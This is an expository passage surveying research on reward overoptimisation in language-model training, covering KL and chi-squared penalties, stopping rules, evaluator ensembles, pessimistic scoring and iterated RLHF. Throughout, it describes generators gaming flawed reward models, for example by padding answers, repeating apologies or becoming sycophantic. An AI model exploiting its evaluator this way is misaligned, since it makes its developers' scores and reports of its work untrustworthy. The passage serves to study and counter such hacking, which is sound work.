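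Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, the 7-billion-parameter Starling and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. For random strings of tokens, it was unclear whether Starling's scores were heavy-tailed, while the smaller model's looked light-tailed. The researchers then searched for token sequences with extreme scores. If the Llama model had produced the best one 1% of the time, it would have moved more than 13 nats, but its average reward would have risen by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it could have missed a heavier tail.

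If errors are light-tailed, the theorem seems to conflict with the overoptimisation that OpenAI's researchers observed. Kwa and colleagues think the explanation is that error and quality are not independent, because the features that fool a reward model may also make an answer worse. In the earlier example of plain and obscure answers, for instance, the errors were normally distributed, but only the worse answers had them. A KL penalty can therefore fail even when the score has light tails.

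### Other measures of distance

KL divergence punishes rare outputs weakly because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. *Correlated Proxies* recommends the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}-1\right].$$

In the example with three answers, lowering the penalty weight from 1 to 0.25 multiplies the KL divergence by about 40 and the chi-squared divergence by about 2,000, from 0.41 to 818. The heavy-tailed example has a KL divergence of 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

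This measure also gives a guarantee. Let $\rho>0$ be the correlation between score and true quality over the starting generator's outputs. Let $\Delta\hat r$ and $\Delta u$ be the changes in their averages, and $\sigma_{\hat r}$ and $\sigma_u$ their original standard deviations. Then

$$\frac{\Delta u}{\sigma_u}\ge\frac1\rho\left(\frac{\Delta\hat r}{\sigma_{\hat r}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

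The bound follows from splitting the standardised score into a part proportional to quality and a part uncorrelated with it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving the generator can raise the average of the uncorrelated part by at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$, so any further rise in the average score must come from higher average quality.

For the three answers, $\rho$ is 0.96. With a penalty weight of 1, the bound guarantees a quality gain of at least 0.19, and the actual gain is 0.22. With a weight of 0.25, the bound allows a loss of up to 1.13, and the actual loss is 1.11. But a developer can easily misestimate $\rho$ from a sample. A sample of 500 outputs has a 61% chance of missing the worthless answer, in which case score and quality would agree perfectly in the sample, suggesting that no penalty was needed.

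*Correlated Proxies* also recommends comparing the situations a generator reaches, not only the choices it makes in each one. In its simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time barely increased a penalty on choices but eventually led to dangerous glucose levels. With the best KL penalty on choices, the true reward (in thousands) was −73.4, no better than the starting policy's −72.6. A chi-squared penalty on situations and choices together raised it to −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward.

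For a chatbot that gives one reply per prompt, the two comparisons are the same. In the language-model experiment, the true reward was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty. That difference is smaller than the variation between the KL runs. All these results use the best penalty weight for each method, which a developer could not identify without measuring true reward.

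Ackermann and colleagues penalise the size of the gradient instead of limiting distance. The gradient measures how sharply the average score responds to small changes in the generator's parameters. They argue that exploits are often narrow peaks in the score, where a small change to the answer would lose the reward. In one run with a judge on grade-school maths, the gradient grew just as the true reward collapsed, and penalising it prevented the collapse. Their theory assumes continuous actions rather than text, and they do not show that the method avoids broad regions where the evaluator is wrong, which might occur if it gave full marks to every long answer.

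### Stopping at an estimated turning point

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a stopping rule that does not require measuring true reward during training. They describe a policy by a vector $\eta$ that records how often it takes each action in each situation. Its total reward is then the dot product of $\eta$ with a vector of rewards. The developer must supply the largest possible angle $\theta$ between the proxy and true reward vectors. Training stops when

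$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved by }\eta}<\sin\theta\times\lVert R\rVert,$$

where $\lVert R\rVert$ is the length of the proxy's vector, after removing any part that no policy can affect.

The rule follows from geometry. If training moves at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy vector, the proxy rises by $\lVert R\rVert\cos\varphi$ per unit of distance. The true reward can fall only if $\varphi+\theta$ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently if $\cos\varphi<\sin\theta$. If the two rewards could differ by 30 degrees, for example, training should stop once the proxy is rising at less than half its maximum rate.

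Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, including grids and branching trees. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule. It never fell when they applied the rule, but stopping too soon reduced reward by an average of between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer's value of $\theta$ is too small. The vector $\eta$ is also hard to compute for large systems, so language-model developers generally need an outside test of when to stop. *EvalStop* (2026), for example, stops a run after several consecutive falls in a separate evaluation score.

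### Limiting best-of-n

In best-of-n, the simplest limit is a smaller $n$. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, estimate the best value from a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. They convert each proxy score to a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1. The winner of $n$ draws has percentile $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$, so if $q(u)$ is the average true quality at that percentile, the expected quality of the winner is

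$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

The method searches for the $n$ at which this stops rising. It needs true scores only once, so they can come from a judge or reward model that is too resource-intensive to use every time.

Khalaf and colleagues state that expected quality has at most one turning point as $n$ grows. This is true if $q$ itself has at most one turning point, but not in general. For example, if $q(u)=u-u^{100}+u^{10000}$, expected quality is 0.82 at $n=10$, 0.18 at $n=1{,}000$ and 0.51 at $n=10{,}000$. Comparing a range of values of $n$ is therefore safer than accepting the first turning point. The sample must also include enough of the highest-scoring outputs, since with $n=1{,}000$ most selected outputs come from the top 0.1%.

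A softer alternative keeps $n$ large but picks among the candidates at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda\hat r}$. A small $\lambda$ makes the choice nearly uniform, and a very large one gives best-of-$n$. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. Best-of-50 picks from that top 5% about 92% of the time. From about $n = 50$ on, random selection with a well-chosen $\lambda$ gave roughly 10% more true reward than best-of-$n$.

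Khattar, Liu and colleagues (*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, 2026) tested both ideas on simulated robots. At each decision, a fixed model proposed up to 75 short sequences of actions, and a physics simulator scored them for progress and safety. The researchers added errors to the simulator, such as noise in the positions of objects.

Across 60 tasks and three kinds of error, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%. With an accurate simulator, it rose to 49.8%. More search still helped on average, but safe completion fell in some groups of tasks. In one group involving people, it fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75.

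Rejecting every action that the simulator predicted to be unsafe did not solve the problem. With noisy positions, this filter still let through an unsafe action in 95 decisions when there were 5 candidates and in 161 when there were 75. Softer selection raised safe completion by about 4 points for two kinds of error and by about 1 point for the third. These gains are uncertain because, with 600 trials per setting, the standard error of the differences is about 3 points. No setting was best for every kind of error.

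### When caution appeared to backfire

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that a generator held closer to its starting point was more prone to reward hacking, the opposite of what these methods assume. They trained three versions of Qwen3-14B on recorded preferences with DPO, using coefficients of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379, where a higher coefficient keeps the model closer to its starting point. They then trained each version further on grade-school maths problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward, and measured true performance by the share of correct answers.

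Hacking was measured by dividing the proxy score and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracting the accuracy ratio from the proxy ratio, and adding up the positive differences over training. By this measure, the most conservative version appeared to suffer the most hacking, with a total of 145.8 compared with 31.1 and 43.0 for the other two.

Sahoo and colleagues argue that conservative training makes a model's answers less varied, confining them to a narrow region where the reward models disagree, and that further training exploits this disagreement. Disagreement did rise with the coefficient, from 1.80 to 2.09. But before the second stage, the three models' outputs were almost equally varied, as measured by entropy. The conservative model's answers were also closer to the reward models' training data. According to the proof in the paper's appendix, entropy rises with the coefficient,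 which is the opposite of the claim the proof is meant to support.

The measure of damage is also doubtful. For most of training the difference was negative because the rescaled proxy score was below the rescaled accuracy, which is not the pattern reward hacking produces. The total ignores all negative values. In the least conservative run the difference reached about −3 million, probably because the starting proxy score was close to zero. The second stage also had its own distance penalty, which grew with the same coefficient, so the runs differed in more than their first stage.

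The paper reports no repeated runs, and three unrelated results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, so the ordering is weak evidence. However, the experiment illustrates a gap in the argument for keeping a generator near its starting point, which is that the generator can stay there and still be far from anything its evaluator was trained to score. The reward models were trained on general chat data, but the second stage used maths problems.

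### The cost of stopping too soon

Setting the limit too loose, which allows exploitation, may do more harm than setting it too tight, which gives up improvement. In the earlier illustration of the reinforcement learning law, the gold score peaks at 1.08 after about 20 nats. Stopping at a quarter of that divergence leaves the score 0.17 below its peak, while continuing to four times that divergence leaves it 0.42 below. In that case, a developer who is unsure where the peak is would do better to stop early, especially if a bad output could cause serious harm.

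Limiting how far the generator moves helps less when it starts out poor at the task. If it gives a correct proof only once in 20,000 attempts, making either that proof or an equally rare piece of nonsense its usual answer requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the starting generator. A limit of 5 nats rules out both, and only a more accurate evaluator can separate them.

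## Ensembles and pessimistic scores

A second evaluator can sometimes help when limiting the generator's movement is not enough. If several evaluators make different mistakes, an output that scores well because of one evaluator's mistake will usually get an ordinary score from the others. The generator then has to find a mistake that most of them share, which should be harder. Researchers call a group of evaluators with combined scores an ensemble.

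When an ensemble's members give an output very different scores, some of them must be wrong. Disagreement is therefore a rough sign of uncertainty, and a developer can respond with pessimism by lowering that output's score.

### Three ways to combine scores

Suppose $J$ evaluators give an output the scores $r_1,\dots,r_J$. The three usual combinations are

$$\text{mean: }\bar r=\frac1J\sum_j r_j,\qquad \text{minimum: }\min_j r_j,\qquad \text{penalised mean: }\bar r-\lambda\,\frac1J\sum_j(r_j-\bar r)^2.$$

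The penalised mean is the mean score minus $\lambda$ times the variance of the scores, where $\lambda$ is a weight that the developer chooses. The table applies each rule to four invented answers, with $\lambda=0.1$.

| Answer | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4, 4, 5, 4, 3 | 4.0 | 3 | 3.96 |
| Trick that fools one evaluator | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 13 | 4.2 | 2 | 2.26 |
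| Padding that fools all five | 1 | 6, 5, 6, 7, 6 | 6.0 | 5 | 5.96 |
| Excellent but unusual | 5 | 1, 9, 1, 9, 5 | 5.0 | 1 | 3.72 |

The fifth evaluator alone would rank the trick above the sound answer, by 13 to 3. The mean also ranks the trick higher, but only slightly, while the minimum and the penalised mean rank the sound answer higher. None of these three rules helps against the padding, which ranks first under all of them.

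The mean still makes the wrong choice here, but it reduces the overrating of the trick from 11 points to 2.2. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the damage a flawed score does in training grows exponentially with the error divided by the weight of the KL penalty. With a penalty weight of 1, an overrating of 11 points makes an answer about 60,000 times likelier relative to correctly scored answers, while an overrating of 2.2 points makes it 9 times likelier. Averaging does not remove errors that the members share, but the paper also proves that if the members' errors are unbiased, optimising the average of more and more evaluators approaches the result of optimising true quality.

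### The first experiments

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested all three rules on language models. They repeated the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the measure of true quality. Each ensemble had five smaller reward models, trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

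In best-of-n with $n$ up to 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the penalised mean showed no overoptimisation, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimisation was harder to control with PPO. The minimum and the penalised mean reduced it, but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the gold score.

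When the generator trained on the plain mean with noisy labels, the variance between the five members' scores grew about 2.5 times, but with the penalised mean it grew by only about 20%. This is what one would expect if the generator had been raising its score by finding outputs that fooled some members and not others. An ensemble of four members did noticeably better than one of three, but a fifth member added little.

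All five members had started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether this limited the benefit. They pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times to get 25 reward models. They did this at three model sizes and for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, holding helpful dialogues, and summarising news accurately.

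Only the differences between a reward model's scores have meaning, so taking the minimum across five models might select the model whose scores happened to be lowest overall. To prevent this, the researchers first added a small training penalty that kept each pair's scores centred near zero.

The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points at every size and on every task. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 outputs, they chose different ones more than half the time, both for Reddit summaries and for dialogue. Models with the same pretraining made the same choice more often and tended to overrate the same outputs.

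Ensembles outperformed single reward models, and ensembles whose members differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning outperformed those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But some flaws persisted in every ensemble. Generators trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and the dialogue generator overused a few stock formats. The padding in the table is a hypothetical example of a similar flaw.

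Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the minimum score worked less well than the other rules, although it had worked well for Coste and colleagues. The two teams used different models, tasks and labels, so no rule has proved best in general.

### How many evaluators an ensemble is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, connect the value of an ensemble to the correlation between its members' errors. Suppose each of $J$ judges has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the sum of the errors contains $J$ terms of $\sigma^2$ and $J(J-1)$ terms of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $J^2$ gives the variance of the average error:

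$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}},\qquad J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

The effective number of judges, $J_{\text{eff}}$, is how many independent judges would give an equally accurate average. With $\rho=0.5$, five judges are equivalent to $5/3$, or about 1.7, independent judges, and a hundred are equivalent to $100/50.5$, or about 2. $J_{\text{eff}}$ never exceeds $1/\rho$, however many judges are added. Reducing the correlation helps more than adding judges, since five judges with $\rho=0.2$ are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones.

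The formula comes from survey sampling, where interviewing ten people in one household reveals less than interviewing ten strangers. Afrin and Shihab cite a study by Kohli (2026) in which a panel of nine leading language models from seven families was equivalent to only about two independent votes. In finance, averaging the scores of five backtest programs that use the same ten years of prices would do almost nothing to reduce overfitting to that decade.

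Afrin and Shihab then ask what happens when a generator searches for high scores. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected overrating of the best of $K$ outputs is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{J_{\text{eff}}}},$$

apart from any error that is equal for all answers to a prompt. This is the earlier limit on the expected maximum, adjusted for the size of the ensemble. With $\sigma=1$ and 100 outputs, the limit is 3.03 for one judge, 2.35 for five judges with $\rho=0.5$, and 2.16 for a hundred.

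By the same formula, five judges with $\rho=0.5$ have the same limit at about 2,150 outputs as one judge has at 100. This extra search is useful for best-of-n, but gradient training can easily optimise beyond this point.

### Errors that every member shares

Disagreement cannot reveal a shared error. To see why, write each judge's error as $e_j=c+u_j$, where $c$ is common to all the judges and $u_j$ is the judge's own. If these parts are independent,

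$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \text{average disagreement}=\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

The common part $c$ adds its full variance to the average error, but it cancels when one judge's score is compared with another's, so it does not contribute to the disagreement. Disagreement can therefore be low even when the average error is large. It can also be high but fairly harmless, if it comes from independent errors that averaging removes.

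No analysis of the same scores can detect an error that all the judges share. The five scores for the padding in the table would be unchanged if its true quality were 6 and the judges had rated it correctly. Afrin and Shihab prove that adding an amount to an output's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves every score unchanged. Finding a shared error therefore requires a measure of quality from outside the ensemble, such as human ratings, an exact test of the answer, or a judge with different flaws.

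An outside measure also has errors, and these can look like errors of the ensemble. If a human rater marks an answer two points too low, every judge will seem to have overrated it by two points. Suppose the outside measure equals true quality plus an error $\eta_1$ that averages zero. The apparent error of the ensemble is then $\bar e-\eta_1$, and its variance is $\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)+\operatorname{Var}(\eta_1)$, which is higher than the ensemble's true error variance, $\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)$.

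A second outside measure, with error $\eta_2$, solves this. Multiply the two apparent errors for each output and average over many outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar e-\eta_1)(\bar e-\eta_2)\big]=\operatorname{Var}(\bar e).$$

The other terms vanish if $\eta_1$, $\eta_2$ and the judges' errors are all independent. In simulations where the true variance was 0.625, estimates from one noisy measure were too high by roughly the variance of that measure's error, while estimates from two measures were within 0.002 of the true value.

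Independence is a strong requirement. If both outside measures favour long answers as much as the judges do, that bias cancels out of both apparent errors and the estimate misses it. Afrin and Shihab recommend using measures that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, rather than two similar language models.

### Tests on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab's first test used reward models from three families, with a model from a fourth family as the outside measure. Two small generators each produced up to 32 answers to each of 200 test prompts. An ensemble of four reward models had an effective size of only about 1.5. Independent noise in the outside measure would make the four models look more alike than they were, so the true effective size could be higher.

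Using these four reward models instead of one reduced the overrating of the chosen answer from 1.19 to 0.80 for one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The loss of quality compared with the best available answer fell only from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. An ensemble can thus make scores much less inflated while only slightly improving the choice of answer.

The second test used grade-school maths problems, which have known answers. A very small generator wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 test problems, and five reward models chose among them.

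| Rule for choosing | Problems with a correct choice |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 7.5% |
| Mean of five | 10.0% |
| Minimum of five | 10.8% |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |
| Perfect choice | 36.7% |

No rule, including two more elaborate ones, differed reliably from the plain mean. Using all five models instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Only 3% of the generator's solutions were correct, so the test had little power to separate the rules. Even so, every rule chose far fewer correct solutions than a perfect evaluator would have chosen from the same set.

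The correction with two outside measures has not yet had a convincing test outside simulation. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges from different families and found that the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the judges tended to prefer opposite answers. Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn the correction into a guarantee about the maths results. With 80 problems, the guarantee was too loose to be informative, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs of answers.

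### Pessimism from a range of scores

A developer can be pessimistic without an ensemble if a single evaluator predicts a range of possible scores for each output. Some reward models do this by treating the final layer's parameters as uncertain, which produces a normal distribution of scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a single pessimistic score from such a distribution:

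$$\tilde r=-\beta\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

In the derivation, an opponent can shift the distribution towards lower scores, but incurs a penalty of $\beta$ per nat of KL divergence. When $\beta$ is small, large shifts incur little penalty and $\tilde r$ approaches the lowest possible score. When $\beta$ is very large, $\tilde r$ approaches the mean. If the scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula becomes exactly $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the penalised mean with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$. The three rules for ensembles are therefore special cases of one formula.

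The penalised mean can be too low when the scores are far from normally distributed, as they are for the trick answer in the table. With $\beta=1$, the formula gives that answer $\tilde r=2.2$, close to its true quality. The matching penalised mean, with $\lambda=0.5$, is −5.5, far below the lowest score that any evaluator gave.

Hahami and colleagues still recommend the penalised version for small ensembles, because five scores are too few to estimate the shape of a distribution. Even an estimate of the variance from five scores has a typical error of about 71%. Their work is purely theoretical, so it does not show which rule would train a better generator.

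### Penalising unfamiliar answers in best-of-n

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) estimate uncertainty from how unfamiliar an answer is. They train a smaller network to reproduce a frozen reward model's internal features on typical answers. The smaller network's error is low on answers like those it has seen and high on unusual ones. Best-of-n then picks the answer that maximises the reward minus a multiple of that error.

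The researchers trained the second network only on grade-school maths (GSM8K), then tested it on GSM8K, harder maths (MATH-500) and a varied set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Each cell gives the best accuracy at any $n$, followed by the accuracy at $n=512$.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model and penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
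| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two tests, the reward model's scores had become misleading and the penalty only partly offset this, so ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best.

Out of 1,000 answers to one maths question, the reward model's top-ranked answer was long and wrong, and did not follow the required format. The penalty moved it down to 996th. On another question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. These examples suggest that the penalty favours answers that look normal. This works when normal answers are usually right, but it would also demote a correct solution by an unusual method.

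The larger versions of the second network reproduced the reward model's features on typical answers with about half the error of the smaller ones. Using them as detectors still led to slightly lower accuracy, apparently because they could also reproduce the features of unusual answers.

### Ignoring updates that depend on fine details

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) apply pessimism to the training update. They ask how much the reward model would have to change to flip the sign of an answer's advantage, which would reverse the update.

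Their answer uses the reward model's last layer, which multiplies a vector of features $h$ by weights $w$. With the group mean as the baseline, answer $j$ has the advantage $A_j=w\cdot(h_j-\bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the average feature vector of the group. Changing $w$ by a vector of length $\epsilon$ can change $A_j$ by at most $\epsilon\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert$. The smallest change that can flip the sign is therefore

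$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}.$$

The method multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 1, and their features lie at distances 2 and 10 from the group average, which gives $\Delta_j$ values of 0.5 and 0.1. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the first answer's advantage falls to 0.6, while the second's becomes −1, so training makes the second answer less likely. An answer that is unlike the rest of its group therefore needs a larger advantage to be reinforced.

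Ono and colleagues tested this on summarisation and general instructions, using another model in place of human judges. In the smallest summarisation test, the starting generator beat human-written references 15.7% of the time. Ordinary training raised this win rate to 21.0%, and the new method raised it to 60.0%. Training with an ensemble of three reward models and a penalty for disagreement left it at 6.1%, below the starting rate, but the ensemble's members were smaller than the single reward model. The new method had the highest win rate in five of six settings.

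The researchers chose every method's settings by the same measure they used for the final comparison, which a developer without a trusted measure could not do. The method still needed a KL penalty, and with a very weak one the gold score collapsed as it did in ordinary training. Small changes to a reward model reveal only fragile judgements. If the model has firmly learned that long answers are better, the signs will survive those changes and the generator will learn to pad its answers.

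### Training an evaluator to underrate the unfamiliar

An older approach builds the pessimism into the evaluator. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, addressed the design of things like proteins and robots, where a model learns from past experiments and a search then looks for the design with the highest predicted score. Their evaluator $f$ learns by minimising

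$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big]+\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{search}}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[f(x)]\Big).$$

The first term fits the measured results $y$. To compute the second, the program starts from known designs and takes 50 steps in whatever direction raises the current prediction, as a search would. Training then lowers the predictions for the designs reached this way and raises those for the known designs. This removes false peaks near the data before the real search begins. The real search also takes 50 steps, so that it stays where the training has had an effect.

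Across seven design tasks, the conservative evaluator averaged a scaled score of 0.985, compared with 0.750 for an ordinary evaluator, 0.852 for the mean of an ensemble and 0.829 for the minimum. Searching with the conservative evaluator also beat the best known design in all seven tasks. The ensembles failed most clearly in designing the body of a four-legged robot. The best design in the data scored 0.565, but searching with the mean of an ensemble produced one that scored 0.445, and searching with the minimum produced one that scored 0.479.

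This method depends on predicting how the search will behave, which is feasible for 50 steps from a known design. It is much harder for a language model trained for thousands of steps, each of which changes what the model outputs next.

### The price of pessimism

Every method in this section gives up some good outputs to avoid bad ones. The excellent but unusual answer in the first table has the highest true quality of the four, and the plain mean ranks it above the sound answer. The minimum and the penalised mean reverse that order because the evaluators disagree about the unusual answer, having been trained on few answers like it.

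Conservative objective models also led to worse results on one task, the design of short DNA sequences that bind to a protein. Designs found with the ordinary evaluator scored 0.977, and those found with the conservative one scored 0.945. The ordinary evaluator was already reliable enough for the search, so making it conservative only limited the search. Trabucco and colleagues note that if $\alpha$ is too large, the search cannot leave the known designs.

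In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off in reinforcement learning. They trained a generator to write programming puzzles that a second model, the solver, would solve in one to three of eight attempts, because puzzles of that difficulty are useful for training the solver. Running the solver on every puzzle would have been slow, so the reward came from a probe, a small classifier that predicts a puzzle's usefulness from the activations of a frozen language model.

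| Reward | Useful puzzles | Share on the most common topic |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 5.3% | 29% |
| One probe | 12.6% | 67% |
| Minimum of two probes | 9.8% | 54% |

The figures for useful puzzles come from running the solver, so they do not depend on the probes. Compared with using a single probe, taking the minimum made the generator concentrate less on one topic but lost more than a third of the gain in useful puzzles.

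Pessimism is therefore more useful when a bad output does serious harm and missing a good one does little, as with medical advice. It suits a search for new drugs or proofs less well, because the most valuable results may be unlike anything in the evaluator's data. Until someone tests such a result, a pessimistic score marks it down just as it would an unfamiliar exploit.

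## Updating the evaluator and checking results outside the training loop

Developers can label some unfamiliar outputs instead of using a pessimistic score to penalise them for lacking labels. They can collect outputs from the generator during training, ask people or a stronger model to compare them, and retrain the evaluator on the results. This keeps the evaluator's training data up to date as the generator's outputs change. In experiments, retraining delayed exploitation of the evaluator but did not prevent it, so developers also need checks that are not used in training.

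### Why a frozen evaluator goes out of date

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an early demonstration in Atari games. Researchers froze the reward model from their most successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. During training, the reward model's scores rose while the actual game score fell sharply.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why even unlimited data from the starting generator may not prevent this. Let $L_\pi(\theta)$ be the average error of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on comparisons between outputs of the generator $\pi$. Training on comparisons from the starting generator $\pi_0$ leads to the parameters $\theta_0$ that minimise $L_{\pi_0}$. Once the generator has changed to $\pi$, the best parameters are the $\theta^*$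 that minimise $L_\pi$, so

$$L_\pi(\theta_0)\ge L_\pi(\theta^*).$$

The two sides are equal before training and usually differ afterwards. If a reward model could represent human preferences exactly, the same parameters would be best for every generator and the gap would disappear. Real reward models only approximate those preferences, and they fit best where they have the most data.

The earlier example of answer lengths shows the effect. Suppose true quality is $z-z^2/4$, where $z$ is an answer's length in standard deviations above the original mean of 200 words. Quality then peaks at 300 words. Suppose also that the reward model can learn only a straight line. For answers averaging 200 words, the best-fitting line has a slope of 1, no matter how many answers the developer collects. The best slope is 0 for answers averaging 300 words and −1 for answers averaging 400 words. A frozen reward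 model keeps the slope of 1, so it keeps rewarding longer answers.

The paper's remedy reuses the old comparisons. It gives each one the weight

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_2\mid x)},$$

so that answers the current generator is likely to write count for more, and then retrains the reward model. Doing this after every update would take too much computation, so the researchers did it in stages. On summarisation and chat tasks, their method outperformed both ordinary PPO and DPO without any new labels.

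But old comparisons quickly become less useful as the generator's answers change. In the length example, when the average length has shifted by $d$ standard deviations, the weighted comparisons are only as informative as a fraction $e^{-2d^2}$ of their original number. A set of 100,000 is equivalent to about 13,500 when answers average 250 words, and about 34 when they average 300. Flattening the weights keeps more comparisons in use but brings back some of the original bias. Once the answers have changed enough, the developer needs new labels.

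### Collecting new comparisons

The full cycle, often called iterated RLHF, has four steps:

1. Sample pairs of answers from the current generator.
2. Have people, or a model standing in for them, choose the better answer in each pair.
3. Retrain the reward model on the new comparisons, with or without the old ones.
4. Train the generator against the new reward model, then return to step 1.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* compared ways of running this cycle over four rounds. The generator had 410 million parameters and the main reward models had 70 million. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied labels for 1,000 prompts in each round.

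New data helped even when the amount stayed the same. Generators trained on a reward model that used only the latest round's comparisons kept a positive gold score beyond about 200 nats, where the first round's generators had fallen below zero. Using the comparisons from every round worked even better, especially between 50 and 200 nats, but each retraining took longer than the last. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did not work as well at this size, although it came close with reward models of 160 million parameters.

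Results also depended on where the generator started each round, and going back to the original generator every time was most reliable. When training continued from the previous round's generator, the damage carried over. These generators overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Their outputs had become less varied, so later training had a narrower range of outputs to learn from. Starting from a blend of old and new parameters led to steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

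The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. In every round, the proxy and gold scores diverged again once the generator's outputs had moved well beyond the newest data. Each update to the reward model extends the range of outputs it scores reliably, but a long enough training run can still take the generator outside that range.

These experiments also make the method look better than it is, because the same gold model supplied the labels and measured the result. If human labellers tend to choose confident wrong answers, each new round of labels again trains the reward model to prefer them.

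The danger is greater without outside labels. Wang and colleagues warn that a generator and an evaluator that adapt only to each other can settle on shared shortcuts. They cite URPO, a system in which the model's self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable evaluator without human preference data. Mixing known answers into a judge's prompts also brings in outside information.

Developers can also deliberately look for flaws in the reward model. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train one model, the Hacker, to find exploits in a frozen reward model. A second model, the Auditor, learns to recognise those exploits from the reward model's internal representations. An Auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. A Hacker trained to game coding rewards also became more sycophantic,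 although it was not rewarded for flattery.

### Giving the evaluator access to the generator's internal states

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The generator learned to keep apologising, and training collapsed. Retraining the whole reward model at every step might have caught this early but would have taken too much computation, so the researchers designed R2M, which updates a small part of the model.

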